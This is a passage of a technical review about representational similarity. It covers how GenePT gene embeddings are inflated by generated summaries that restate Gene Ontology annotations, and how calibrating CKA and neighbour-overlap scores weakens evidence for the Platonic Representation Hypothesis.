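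Hu and colleagues' results suggest that co-occurrence has some influence. Agreement with both kinds of static vector was highest for words in dense neighbourhoods, those with many similar words around them. Agreement between models in scrambled context did not vary with density. However, the researchers measured density with word2vec itself, so dense words may be those that word2vec represents in most detail.

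Karkada and colleagues explain the arrangement of a few families of words that vary along one obvious dimension, whereas Hu and colleagues measure agreement over a general vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues also accept that their theory leaves out context, so it cannot explain how a prompt moves "May" back towards the circle.

*Structure Before Collapse* points to another possible limit. In its simplest toy language, each input consists of an identification number, a shade such as dark red and a variety of shape such as small circle, and the answer is a label such as "red circle". Each label is a separate answer, so the answers don't indicate that a red circle is more like a red square than like a blue star. Small transformers nevertheless grouped inputs by shared colour and shape early in training. With enough capacity and time, they later moved towards spacing the labels equally.

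This is evidence against theories in which contexts resemble each other only if the same words follow them. It is weaker evidence against a theory based on word pairs. "Dark red" and "light red" both occur with the same four labels, from red circle to red star, so a table of word pairs would still place them together. The fact that the structure fades may be a bigger problem for the word-pair theory, since the word counts stay the same throughout training while the geometry changes.

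None of the opposing evidence shows that anything other than text produced the shared geometry. Word order, grammar and long-range context are also properties of text, and a model can learn from them without any other contact with the world. A more direct test would subtract the similarities in M from each model's kernel, as Cui and colleagues did with the similarities between raw images, and measure how much the models still agree beyond pairs of words. If the models were trained only on text, the world could still have shaped this remaining agreement only through what people wrote.

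## Gene embeddings tested on annotations that their input text already contains

A language model learns from more text than anyone can inspect, so researchers rarely know which sentences made it agree with a knowledge base. Gene embeddings built from written descriptions are easier to investigate because each vector comes from one short text that a researcher can read, edit and encode again. For about a third of human genes, that text can include a prose version of the gene's annotations from the knowledge base that researchers use to test the embedding.

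### From annotation to sentence to vector

The Gene Ontology (GO) has separate branches for molecular functions (such as "DNA binding"), biological processes (such as "DNA repair") and cellular components (such as "nucleus"). Each branch is a hierarchy in which a term can have several parents, as *GO2Vec* explains. Each gene annotation records the kind of evidence behind it, such as an experiment on that gene or an inference from related genes.

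*Automated generation of gene summaries at the Alliance of Genome Resources* (Kishore, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Alliance, a group of databases that includes GO, turns annotations into prose. A program inserts a gene's terms into templates, such as "Involved in" followed by a list of processes. It lists at most three terms per GO branch and, if a gene has more, looks for broader terms that cover several specific ones. It uses annotations from experiments where it can and other evidence otherwise. Sentences based on predictions begin with "Predicted to". By 2022 the Alliance had more than 122,000 of these summaries for humans and six other species, according to *Harmonizing model organism data in the Alliance of Genome Resources*.

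In February 2022, the US database NCBI Gene began displaying the Alliance's summaries for genes that had none from its own curators. Chen and Zou (2024) then used these summaries as input to GenePT, which they introduced in *Simple and effective embedding model for single-cell biology built from ChatGPT*. GenePT uses an OpenAI text-embedding model to turn a description of each gene into a vector, originally of 1,536 numbers. Other researchers have used these vectors to predict how cells respond when a gene is altered (*Scouter predicts transcriptional responses to genetic perturbations with large language model embeddings*) and as input to a model of drug targets (*Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development*).

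Suppose a curator records that a protein is found in the nucleus. The Alliance's program writes "Located in nucleus", NCBI Gene displays the sentence, and GenePT encodes it. A researcher then tests whether GenePT's vector can predict the protein's location, using the curator's record as the correct answer. The prediction may be correct only because the encoded text already stated the location.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When gene summaries reveal the answers* that 6,172 of 19,256 human protein-coding genes (32.1%) had generated summaries. The share was 58% for genes with 1 to 10 linked publications and 6% for those with 101 to 1,000, so the circularity is most common among little-studied genes, where predictions would be most useful. On average, a generated summary contained the exact names of 29% of the gene's GO terms in the test, compared with 1.4% for summaries by NCBI's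 curators.

GenePT's 2023 archive labelled the Alliance's summaries as such. The 2024 release kept the sentences but dropped the labels, so someone who downloaded the text could easily miss that they came from the Alliance. Wu and colleagues could still identify nearly all of the summaries from their opening phrases.

### A probe score, and what would happen to RSA

Wu and colleagues tested the embeddings with two probes and did not compute RSA or CKA. They trained each probe on four fifths of the genes to predict 4,949 GO terms from a gene's vector, then tested it on the remaining fifth. One probe was linear, and the other was a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) with one hidden layer.

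Their measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a single gene, it is the probability that a randomly chosen term the gene has scores higher than a randomly chosen term it lacks, with a tie counting as half. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to the two terms a gene has, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three terms it lacks. The term the gene has scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an average AUROC of 0.5.

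The same circularity would affect any comparison between these embeddings and GO. If every gene has m GO terms and its description simply lists them, a program with no knowledge of biology could record which terms appear in each description. Two genes with s terms in common would then have a cosine similarity of s/m, and their Jaccard similarity in GO would be s/(2m − s). Both rise with s, so they rank pairs of genes in the same order, and RSA with Spearman's coefficient would be 1. Linear CKA between the program's vectors and the table of annotations would also be 1, because the two are identical.

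Real summaries list only some of a gene's terms, so the effect would be smaller. More elaborate reference matrices would not avoid it. The software package *GOSim* can compute similarities between genes in several ways, including one that produces a kernel suitable for CKA, but all of them start from the annotations.

### Removing the generated summaries

Wu and colleagues encoded GenePT's text with a newer model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with and without the generated summaries. Removing a summary left only the gene's symbol in place of a description. They trained separate probes on the two versions and tested them on the same genes. For genes with 1 to 10 publications, removing the summaries lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.078 (95% interval 0.072 to 0.084) and the multilayer probe's by 0.033. Across all genes, the drops were 0.034 and 0.010.

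The table gives the average AUROC for genes with 1 to 10 publications.

| Input | Linear probe | Multilayer probe |
|---|---|---|
| GenePT text with all summaries | 0.897 | 0.952 |
| Generated summaries removed | 0.819 | 0.918 |
| Generated summaries replaced by a language model's text | 0.812 | 0.906 |
| Gene symbol only, for every gene | 0.843 | not run |
| Protein sequence model (GB.Protein-16B) | 0.865 | 0.940 |
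| How common each term is, ignoring the gene | 0.808 | not applicable |

Removing the generated summaries from the text lowered the linear probe's score by 0.078, which is most of its advantage over a baseline that uses no information about the gene. That baseline ranks the terms by how common they are and scores 0.808. The probe beat it by 0.089 with the original text and by only 0.011 without the summaries.

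But some of that drop probably has nothing to do with GO. The linear probe did better when every gene had only its symbol (0.843) than when some genes also had a description (0.819). More text should not make prediction harder, so the linear probe may have done worse because its input mixed full descriptions with bare symbols. The multilayer probe can treat the two kinds of input differently, which may be why its drop was smaller.

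Wu and colleagues also warn that their scoring program handled ties incorrectly. In the example above, if the weaker real term had scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, it would have tied with one of the other terms, and the correct AUROC would be 5.5/6, or 0.92. A program that orders tied terms arbitrarily would return either 0.83 or 1. The original predictions are no longer available to rescore, so the researchers call the size of the drop provisional. Ties should be rare for these two probes because their scores are continuous, and the researchers left out a nearest-neighbour probe that produces many ties. The error does not affect the count of generated summaries.

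### Controls for other explanations

Removing a summary removes the whole description of the gene, not just its GO terms. To measure the effect of losing a description, Wu and colleagues removed NCBI's own summaries from genes with similar numbers of publications and GO terms. The linear probe's AUROC fell by 0.054, compared with 0.141 for the genes that lost a generated summary. The generated summaries therefore contributed 0.087 more to the probe's AUROC than NCBI's did, though the matched genes could still differ in other ways.

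They also replaced the generated summaries with descriptions that another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced without source text. Scores were slightly lower than with no description, which suggests that a fluent description alone is not enough to restore them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small model may have learned little about obscure genes and its descriptions may be wrong.

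Chen and Zou's choice of encoder doesn't explain the result either. Four other neural encoders showed drops of 0.088 to 0.092, and TF-IDF showed a smaller drop of 0.043. TF-IDF represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. It isn't pretrained, so its advantage had to come from the words in the summaries.

GB.Protein-16B, a protein model trained only on amino acid sequences, provides a comparison that doesn't involve the text. With both kinds of probe, it scored below GenePT's text when the generated summaries were present and above it when they were absent. The published GenePT vectors show the same pattern without any editing of the text. Wu and colleagues compared genes that have generated summaries with genes that do not, and subtracted the corresponding difference for the protein model because some genes are easier to predict. GenePT's remaining advantage on the genes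 with generated summaries was 0.081. When they repeated this with embeddings of descriptions written by GPT-3.5, the same group of genes scored 0.034 lower than the others.

Sequence models are not completely independent of GO, because some GO annotations are inferred from related sequences. A sequence model could match those annotations by grouping the same related proteins.

### Little shared wording, but a shared source

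The most surprising control used descriptions of function written by curators at UniProt, a protein database. Among 1,938 genes with 1 to 10 publications, the linear probe scored 0.909 with the generated summary, 0.905 with UniProt's description and 0.756 with the symbol alone. UniProt's text therefore made up about 97% of the difference between the symbol and the generated summary, although Wu and colleagues had expected less than half. Yet it contained only 3.0% of the GO terms word for word, compared with 29.5% for the generated summaries.

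UniProt's descriptions may help because they are informative, or because the same curators produced both the descriptions and some of the answers, since UniProt assigned 24% of the manual GO annotations for human genes. To test the second explanation, the researchers compared terms that UniProt's curators had assigned to a gene with terms that others had assigned to it. Replacing NCBI's curator-written summaries with UniProt's improved the ranking of UniProt's own terms by 0.038 more than it improved the ranking of the others. For genes with generated summaries, the difference was 0.075 when UniProt's text was compared with the gene symbol alone.

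The shared source therefore contributes to the score but probably does not account for all of it. The overall gain from UniProt's text in those genes was about 0.15, twice the extra gain for UniProt's own terms, so scores for terms from other curators probably improved too. This doesn't prove that those terms are independent of UniProt's text, because different curators may have read the same papers.

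The pattern was similar in yeast, where every available NCBI summary was generated. NCBI's text scored 0.954, descriptions by the yeast database's curators 0.902, a sequence model 0.858 and gene symbols 0.731. The yeast curators also supply the GO annotations, so their descriptions are not an independent comparison either.

### Experimental evidence and later annotations

Researchers often restrict GO tests to annotations with experimental support so that predictions do not count as correct answers. This makes the reference more reliable but does not remove the circularity, because the Alliance's program gives priority to those same annotations when it writes its sentences. With only experimental annotations, the drop for genes with 1 to 10 publications was 0.098 instead of 0.078. Sentences that began with phrases such as "Involved in" accounted for 92% of the drop, and sentences that began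 with "Predicted to" accounted for none of it.

Testing on annotations that curators added later works better if the text predates those annotations. Wu and colleagues trained probes on the annotations of February 2025 and tested them on genes that gained their first term in the benchmark after that. For this test, they ranked genes for each term rather than terms for each gene. With NCBI's text from October 2026, the multilayer probe scored 0.861 when the generated summaries were included and 0.800 when they were removed, because the Alliance had already written the new annotations into the summaries. With GenePT's text from 2023, the summaries no longer helped: the probe scored 0.789 with them and 0.798 without them.

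Text that predates an annotation can still contain what curators already knew about the gene. A benchmark by Zhong and colleagues tests predictions of experimental annotations from after March 2024, for genes that may have earlier ones. None of the generated summaries from 2023 for the correct genes named the term being predicted, yet removing the generated summaries lowered the AUROC by 0.024. Most of the drop came from comparisons with incorrect genes that had generated summaries. For example, a summary that places a protein in the cell membrane could help a probe rule it out as a DNA-repair protein. Using earlier annotations is legitimate for completing a gene's existing record, but a claim to predict function without them needs a different test.

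### Useful information in circular text

The generated summaries also helped the multilayer probe predict facts that came from laboratory measurements and genetic data rather than from GO. Including them raised its AUROC by about 0.02 on whether cells need a gene to survive, whether damaging variants of the gene are rare in people, and whether the gene is active mainly in certain tissues. For example, a sentence that links a gene to protein production could help a probe predict that cells need that gene to survive.

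The summaries can therefore contain real biological information and still inflate a score against GO. Removing them from every application would discard that information. Boyle, Aquib and colleagues (2025), in *Natural language processing of gene descriptions for overrepresentation analysis with GeneTEA*, combine descriptions from the Alliance, NCBI and UniProt in a tool that finds what the genes on a list have in common. Including existing annotations makes sense there because the tool is meant to summarise what people already know.

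The effect on published benchmarks also varies. Including the generated summaries raised the average score by 0.016 across 56 GO terms in Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, but by only 0.0015 on a test of disease genes. Removing them changed GenePT's score on pairs of interacting genes by 0.005, even though shared GO annotations defined the pairs.

### Comparing distances directly

Some studies compare the geometry of gene or protein embeddings with biological knowledge without training a probe. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, tested whether pairs of genes in the same GO process have more similar embeddings than pairs with only one gene in the process. A process passed if the p-value was below 0.05 and the effect size (Cliff's delta) was at least 0.147. With the four best text encoders, 88.7% to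 96.0% of 4,146 processes passed. At the minimum delta, a pair inside the process is more similar than a mixed pair only about 57% of the time, so a process can pass without its genes forming a tight cluster.

Tan and colleagues mainly used descriptions that a language model had written from PubMed sentences, and NCBI's summaries gave comparable results for GO. They also got similar results on 136 GO processes that were added to a gene-set database after the date of the PubMed text, so the descriptions could not have been copied from these new sets. But genes in a new set may already have shared older annotations, and curators may have built the set from the same literature, so common sources could still explain the match between embeddings and annotations.

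*Gene set proximity analysis* comes closer to RSA. It takes gene embeddings derived from a protein interaction network and compares the distance between two genes' embeddings with the number of steps between the genes in the network and with the similarity of their GO processes. Genes with closer embeddings were fewer steps apart. Because the embeddings came from that network, this confirms that the method preserved its input. The comparison with GO is more informative if the network and the annotations come from different experiments.

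Gene embeddings built without text can also match GO. *From genome to phenome* places genes near each other if mutations in them tend to occur in the same tumours. A gene and its nearest neighbour in the embedding shared a GO annotation 36% more often than chance. The tumour data contain no GO terms, so this match can't come from GO terms in generated sentences. But it could arise simply because tumours often lose adjacent stretches of a chromosome, and genes that sit side by side sometimes have related functions.

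An embedding can also take the ontology itself as input. *Partial order relation–based gene ontology embedding improves protein function prediction* embeds GO terms, uses the embeddings to measure protein similarity, and correlates that similarity with the proteins' shared domains (recognisable segments of a protein). However, databases assign some GO annotations automatically because a protein contains a particular domain. If the comparison includes those annotations, the similarity scores already depend partly on the domains they are tested against.

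*Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Guo and Henao, 2026) trains a model to embed individual cells, partly by maximising the rank correlation between distances in the embedding and distances in the Cell Ontology, a hierarchy of cell types. This training objective is nearly RSA, calculated separately for each cell. A high RSA score with the same ontology would therefore show mainly that training had worked, unless the test used cell types left out of training.

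### A provenance check

These cases suggest that any comparison between an embedding and a knowledge base should begin with a record of where each item's input came from and what its authors consulted. The record has to stay with the data, because later users cannot always reconstruct it. Wu and colleagues could identify generated summaries by their stock phrases, but fluent text from a language model would have none. *WormBase 2024* describes a worm genetics database's plans to explore using such models to summarise little-studied genes.

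Researchers can then count how many items have input derived from the knowledge base, and how often the text states a reference fact outright. These counts give only a minimum estimate of how much the input depends on the reference, as UniProt's descriptions show. Researchers should also check whether the same people or documents produced both the input and the reference.

The next step is to remove or replace the suspect input, then recompute the score and its permutation null for the same items. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text instead shows how much of the change comes from having less information. RSA has an advantage over a probe here because it needs no retraining, so the difference in score depends only on the changed vectors.

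Researchers could also compute the RSA score separately for gene pairs with two, one or no generated summaries. Among genes with 1 to 10 publications, 58% have generated summaries, so both genes have one in about 34% of pairs (0.58²). Across all human genes, the figure is only about 10%. Two generated summaries may look alike because they share a template, regardless of what the genes do. Partial RSA can control for this with a matrix that records whether two texts have the same source.

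Finally, the comparison needs at least one input or reference from a source other than the literature. *Evaluation of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings* (Brechtmann, Bechtler and colleagues, 2023) built one embedding from a full protein network that includes evidence from the literature, and another from the experimental evidence alone. Comparing the two shows how much the results depend on the literature. Laboratory measurements can likewise provide a reference from outside the literature.

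The check is harder when the suspect text is in a model's training data. Even in Wu and colleagues' study, deleting a summary from the input did not remove whatever the encoder had memorised about the gene. When they hid gene names in a longer version of the text that included UniProt's descriptions, the linear probe's score for genes with 1 to 10 publications fell from 0.912 to 0.865. The names may have triggered memorised facts or revealed which genes belong to the same family.

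If researchers cannot retrain the model, they could use old versions of the knowledge base as a partial substitute. They would take entries that editors corrected after the model was trained and test whether the model shares the old errors. Shared errors would suggest copying from the knowledge base or from its editors' sources.

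## Images and text: convergence before and after correction for chance

The studies of gene embeddings needed evidence from outside the written literature. Photographs provide such evidence for everyday objects. If a vision model trained only on photographs has a geometry similar to a language model's, it can't have learned that geometry from text, and the objects themselves become a plausible common cause.

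Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turned this idea into a general prediction. They describe images and text as projections of one underlying world, and argue that models which capture either kind of data better should represent that world increasingly alike. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and the models are converging on a shared statistical model of the world that casts them.

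### The argument for convergence

Huh and colleagues give three general reasons why better models should become more alike. The more tasks a model is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Neural networks also favour simple solutions, which should keep large models from using their extra capacity to diverge.

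Models could satisfy all three conditions and still converge on some quirk of their data, so Huh and colleagues add a mathematical argument about what the models converge to. The world in this argument is a sequence of discrete events. A camera or a writer turns each event into an observation, always in the same way, and no two events produce the same observation. A model then learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random, which is a form of contrastive learning. With enough data and dimensions, the best representation f satisfies

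⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ) + constant

The logarithm is pointwise mutual information, which the word co-occurrence matrix in an earlier section approximates. If two events occur together four times as often as chance predicts, its value is log 4, or about 1.39. Because each event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, the two photographs also occur together four times as often as chance predicts, and so do the two sentences. A vision model and a language model that both reach the optimum therefore have the same table of inner products, apart from a constant that centring removes. Their scores on CKA, RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap would all be 1.

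The conclusion depends on the one-to-one assumption. Suppose poodles appear with sofas four times as often as chance, and wolfhounds, which are equally common, appear with them at the chance rate. Photographs preserve this difference. If a text calls both animals "dog", that word appears with "sofa" 2.5 times as often as chance, and no amount of training on the text will recover the two separate rates. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words may not convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph can. They suggest that the amount of information two such sources share would limit how closely models of them agree.

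"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also tests its argument on real data. It builds one layout of colours from how often they occur together in CIFAR-10 photographs and others from language models. Both kinds roughly match CIELAB, a colour space designed to reflect human perception. Colour is a favourable case for the hypothesis because colours are easy to name and to photograph. However, cameras record colour in three channels chosen to suit human eyes, so the match with human perception may come partly from the camera.

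### The evidence in 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. They grouped the models by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each did well, and found that the most capable models were the most alike. To compare vision with language, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then computed nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10.

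Agreement between a language model's neighbours and those of the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. Larger vision models also agreed more with language models. CLIP scored highest, as one would expect, because it learns from images paired with captions. More detailed captions raised the scores too, which fits the idea that missing information limits agreement. Other researchers had already connected vision models to language models through a single linear map and obtained good image captions.

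But the highest overlap was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. The trend also depended on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA, even between models of the same kind of data.

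### Why wider models get higher scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two features of larger models can raise similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated. One is width, the number of dimensions in an embedding.

Suppose two spaces each have d dimensions, and every coordinate of every item is independent noise of equal variance. Linear CKA adds up the squared covariances between each coordinate of one space and each coordinate of the other. The true covariances are all zero, but estimates from n items miss zero by about 1/√n. Squaring makes all these errors positive, so they can't cancel, and the d² of them add up to about d²/n. The corresponding sum within each space is about d + d²/n, where d comes from the real variances and the rest from the same kind of error. Dividing the first sum by the second gives

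CKA expected by chance ≈ (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

With 1,000 items, two unrelated spaces score about 0.5 if both have 1,000 dimensions and about 0.89 if both have 8,000. When the widths differ, the expected score is the geometric mean of the scores for each width. A vision model of width 1,000 would therefore score about 0.58 against an unrelated language model of width 2,000 and 0.67 against one of width 8,000, which would look like convergence on a chart. Real embeddings vary far more along some directions than others, so their effective number of dimensions is smaller than their width and the inflation is usually milder.

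Width also inflates the score of spaces that do share structure. If the true CKA is 0.25, a sample with as many dimensions as items gives a score of about 0.63. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of items, the score approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value.

The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items it is just under 0.01, so chance explains very little of the 0.16 overlap.

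### Choosing the best pair of layers

The other source of inflation is model depth. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every layer with every other and report the highest score. A 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 384 layer pairs. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 384 would be about 3.0 standard deviations above their average. Models with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920 pairs, and the highest score would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller, but the highest score still tends to rise with the number of pairs.

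Gröger and colleagues correct both inflations with an extended version of the permutation test. They shuffle the pairing of images and captions, apply the same shuffle to every layer, compute the whole table of layer scores and keep the highest. Repeating this gives the distribution of best scores for unrelated items. Its 95th percentile, counting the real score as one of the values, becomes the threshold τ, and the calibrated score is

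(real score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the real score is below τ. A perfect match still scores 1. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because the choice of the best pair inflates the score again.

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the observed score is 0.625 and the chance level is 0.5. If τ is close to the chance level, the formula gives a calibrated score of about 0.125/0.5 = 0.25, the true value.

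### What calibration removed

In their main test, Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs, using the same 1,024 images and captions. The ratio of dimensions to items ranged from 0.19 to 8. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ranking by ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
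| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The trends in the first two measures shrank by about half, to correlations of 0.45 and 0.39. The trends in the two neighbour-based measures remained. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA with a narrow kernel, which is sensitive to the distances between close neighbours, and found no agreement after calibration. They concluded that models come to agree on which items are near one another but not on how near. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a weaker form of the Platonic one. Models that match on every distance also match on every neighbourhood, but they can match on every neighbourhood without matching on every distance.

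Their results with video were similar, except that neighbour overlap rose with the language model's ability only for the two larger video models. Smaller video models may have represented too little for a better language model to match.

The correction weakens the 2024 evidence less than it might seem to, because Huh and colleagues based their main chart on nearest-neighbour overlap and had already found little convergence with CKA. The correction mainly undermines claims of convergence that rely on CKA or Procrustes scores. It also tests only whether two models' representations are related at all, which is a low bar when the models are given related inputs. Even untrained language models can have a high CKA with one another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones.

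### Why no estimator of CKA is unbiased

Removing the bias from the CKA estimate itself, as an alternative to calibration, is impossible in general. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no formula applied to a finite sample gives the true value on average for every possible pair of representations. The same holds for squared Procrustes distance.

Coin tosses illustrate why such limits exist. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the average value of anything computed from ten tosses is a polynomial in p, because the probability of each sequence is a product of powers of p and 1 − p. The square root of p is not a polynomial, so no formula based on ten tosses can equal √p on average for every coin. Similarly, CKA divides by square roots of quantities that depend on the data.

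Each part of CKA can still have an unbiased estimate. Xiong and colleagues trace the upward bias to two kinds of coincidence. The usual formula compares each input with itself as well as with other inputs, and each neuron (a single dimension of the embedding) with itself as well as with other neurons. Something compared with itself always matches, which inflates the average. Existing corrections leave these terms out. Xiong and colleagues combine them to estimate the squared distance between two centred kernels:

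CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩

CKD uses the same three inner products as CKA but adds and subtracts them instead of dividing, so the estimate stays unbiased. But unlike CKA, it changes when either space is rescaled, and it has no fixed range from 0 to 1. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that CKD is the better measure in general.

They also show that the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times (CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂ for M inputs and N₁ and N₂ neurons sampled from the two systems. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each system, ε is 0.021. Ten times as many inputs would lower it only to 0.0201, while ten times as many neurons would lower it to 0.003. The number of neurons matters most for brain recordings, which capture few of them. Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, but they still have to choose a sample of inputs.

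Xiong and colleagues object that a zero point from resampling does not correct the biased sampling behind the score. For the random data in the earlier example, the objection is partly valid when the two spaces have different widths. With 1,000 items and a vision model of width 1,000, calibrated CKA would be about 97% of the true value for a language model of width 2,000 but only 71% for one of width 8,000, so calibration could hide part of a real upward trend. The effect should be smaller for real embeddings, which have fewer effective dimensions, and Gröger and colleagues report that their calibration closely matches an analytical correction for the bias in CKA. Even so, the fall from 0.86 to 0.45 may not be an exact measure of how much of the trend was spurious.

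### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

CKA uses the sizes of similarities between all pairs of items, while nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the identities of each item's closest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that Gröger and colleagues changed both which pairs were covered and whether the sizes of similarities counted, so their results cannot show which change mattered. Separating the two required a measure that covers the whole set of items but ignores the sizes of similarities.

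This comparison uses the minimum spanning tree of each space. An algorithm builds the tree by adding links between pairs of items, from shortest to longest, and skipping any link between items already connected through others. It stops when all n items are connected, which takes n − 1 links. The score is the proportion of links that the two trees share. For unrelated spaces it averages 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 items.

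If dog, wolf, oak and rose lie at 0, 1, 5 and 7 on a line, the tree's links are dog–wolf, wolf–oak and oak–rose. If a second space puts them at 0, 10, 11 and 100, the tree has the same three links, so the score is 1. But in the second space the wolf is ten times as far from the dog as from the oak, and only half of the items keep the same nearest neighbour.

The researchers reused the 204 pairs of models and the best-layer calibration. All the pairs had significant agreement on both neighbours and spanning trees, and larger models generally agreed more on both measures. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. The researchers conclude that models converge on which items are related at both the local and the global scale.

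The evidence for the global part of this conclusion is weaker than the correlation suggests. An item's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the spanning tree, and these links make up at least half of any tree. The score therefore partly measures local agreement, so its high correlation with neighbour overlap is unsurprising. The researchers accept that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. Comparing only the links that do not join nearest neighbours would be a stricter test.

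To take distances into account again, they rescaled the distances in each space and then gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log ratio of its two lengths| / τ). Here τ is a tolerance, not the threshold in the calibration formula. The larger it is, the less a difference in length reduces the weight. The table shows how much of the original score remained on average.

| τ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one space | Neighbour score retained | Spanning-tree score retained |
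|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some drop was inevitable, because any difference in length lowers the score more as τ falls. The neighbour figures are roughly what one would expect if shared links differed in length by about 17% on average, with small differences more common than large ones. If so, the models' distances agree loosely, but not to within the roughly 1% that the test requires.

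The change in the size trend is more informative. As the distance requirement became stricter, the rank correlation between model size and agreement weakened at both scales, for both language and vision models. A uniform reduction in the scores would not have changed their ranking, so larger models seem to agree more about which items belong together but not much more about exact distances. The same pattern appeared with another distance measure and with 143 pairs of video and text models.

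As the requirement for significance became stricter, global agreement failed to meet it for more pairs than local agreement did. With τ at 0.01, global agreement was significant for 98.5% of the 204 pairs. At 0.001, it was significant for 85.3%, while local agreement was still significant for all of them. At 0.0001, the strictest setting, local agreement was significant for 89.7% of pairs and global agreement for 40.2%.

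### More candidates for each neighbour

All of these image–text results come from the same 1,024 images and captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a small set can only show coarse agreement. If the set contains only a few photographs of cars, both models will pick them as neighbours of another car, because nothing closer is available.

Suppose two models sort items into the same 100 equal categories but each arranges them at random within each category. With 1,000 items, each item shares its category with nine others, so its nine nearest neighbours are the same in both models and the overlap is 1. With a million items, each category holds 10,000, and the overlap for nine neighbours falls to about 0.0009. The models still agree fully on the categories, but which nine items are nearest now depends on the random arrangement within them.

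Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They compared DINOv2, a vision model that learns without labels, with the language model OpenLLaMA. For ten neighbours, the overlap fell from 0.135 with the original items to 0.008 with 15 million. For one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

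An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level of ten in 15 million, so the models do share some neighbourhood structure. But pairs of models for the same kind of data kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more candidates does not in itself make neighbours arbitrary. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of each collection, whatever its size, agreement between images and text stayed stable. In the original set, ten neighbours are almost exactly 1% of the items. What Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is therefore agreement about fairly broad groups, and the same criticism applies to spanning trees of 1,024 items.

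The link between agreement and language ability also depends on this coarseness. Among a million candidates, better language models no longer agreed noticeably more with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, but the trend returned when the researchers used the nearest 1%. Even in the original set, the trend did not extend to newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and used the 2024 trend line to predict the agreement of those that outperformed the best model in the original study. When they measured ability by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were less accurate than the newer models' average agreement would have been. The line did somewhat better when they measured ability by text prediction or a test of common sense. They got the same result with four sizes of DINOv2 but tried no other kind of vision model, so better models of another kind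 might still raise agreement.

Koepke and colleagues also tested the assumption that images and captions match one to one. Adding several generated captions for each image, or several generated images for each caption, lowered the overlap. They treat this as a flaw in the measure rather than evidence of disagreement, because an image's nearest neighbours are then often other versions of the same scene, which have no equivalent among the texts.

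### Whether better captions close the gap

Agreement on fine detail could be low because captions leave the detail out. Koepke and colleagues tested this with photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 categories and generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length up to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. At that point, CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of its value between two vision models, and the corresponding figure for RSA was 51–58%.

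The difference between CKA and RSA is consistent with CKA giving more weight to directions with large variance. Three shared directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA between images and text was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all of them. The other directions were not noise, because they matched across models of the same kind of data.

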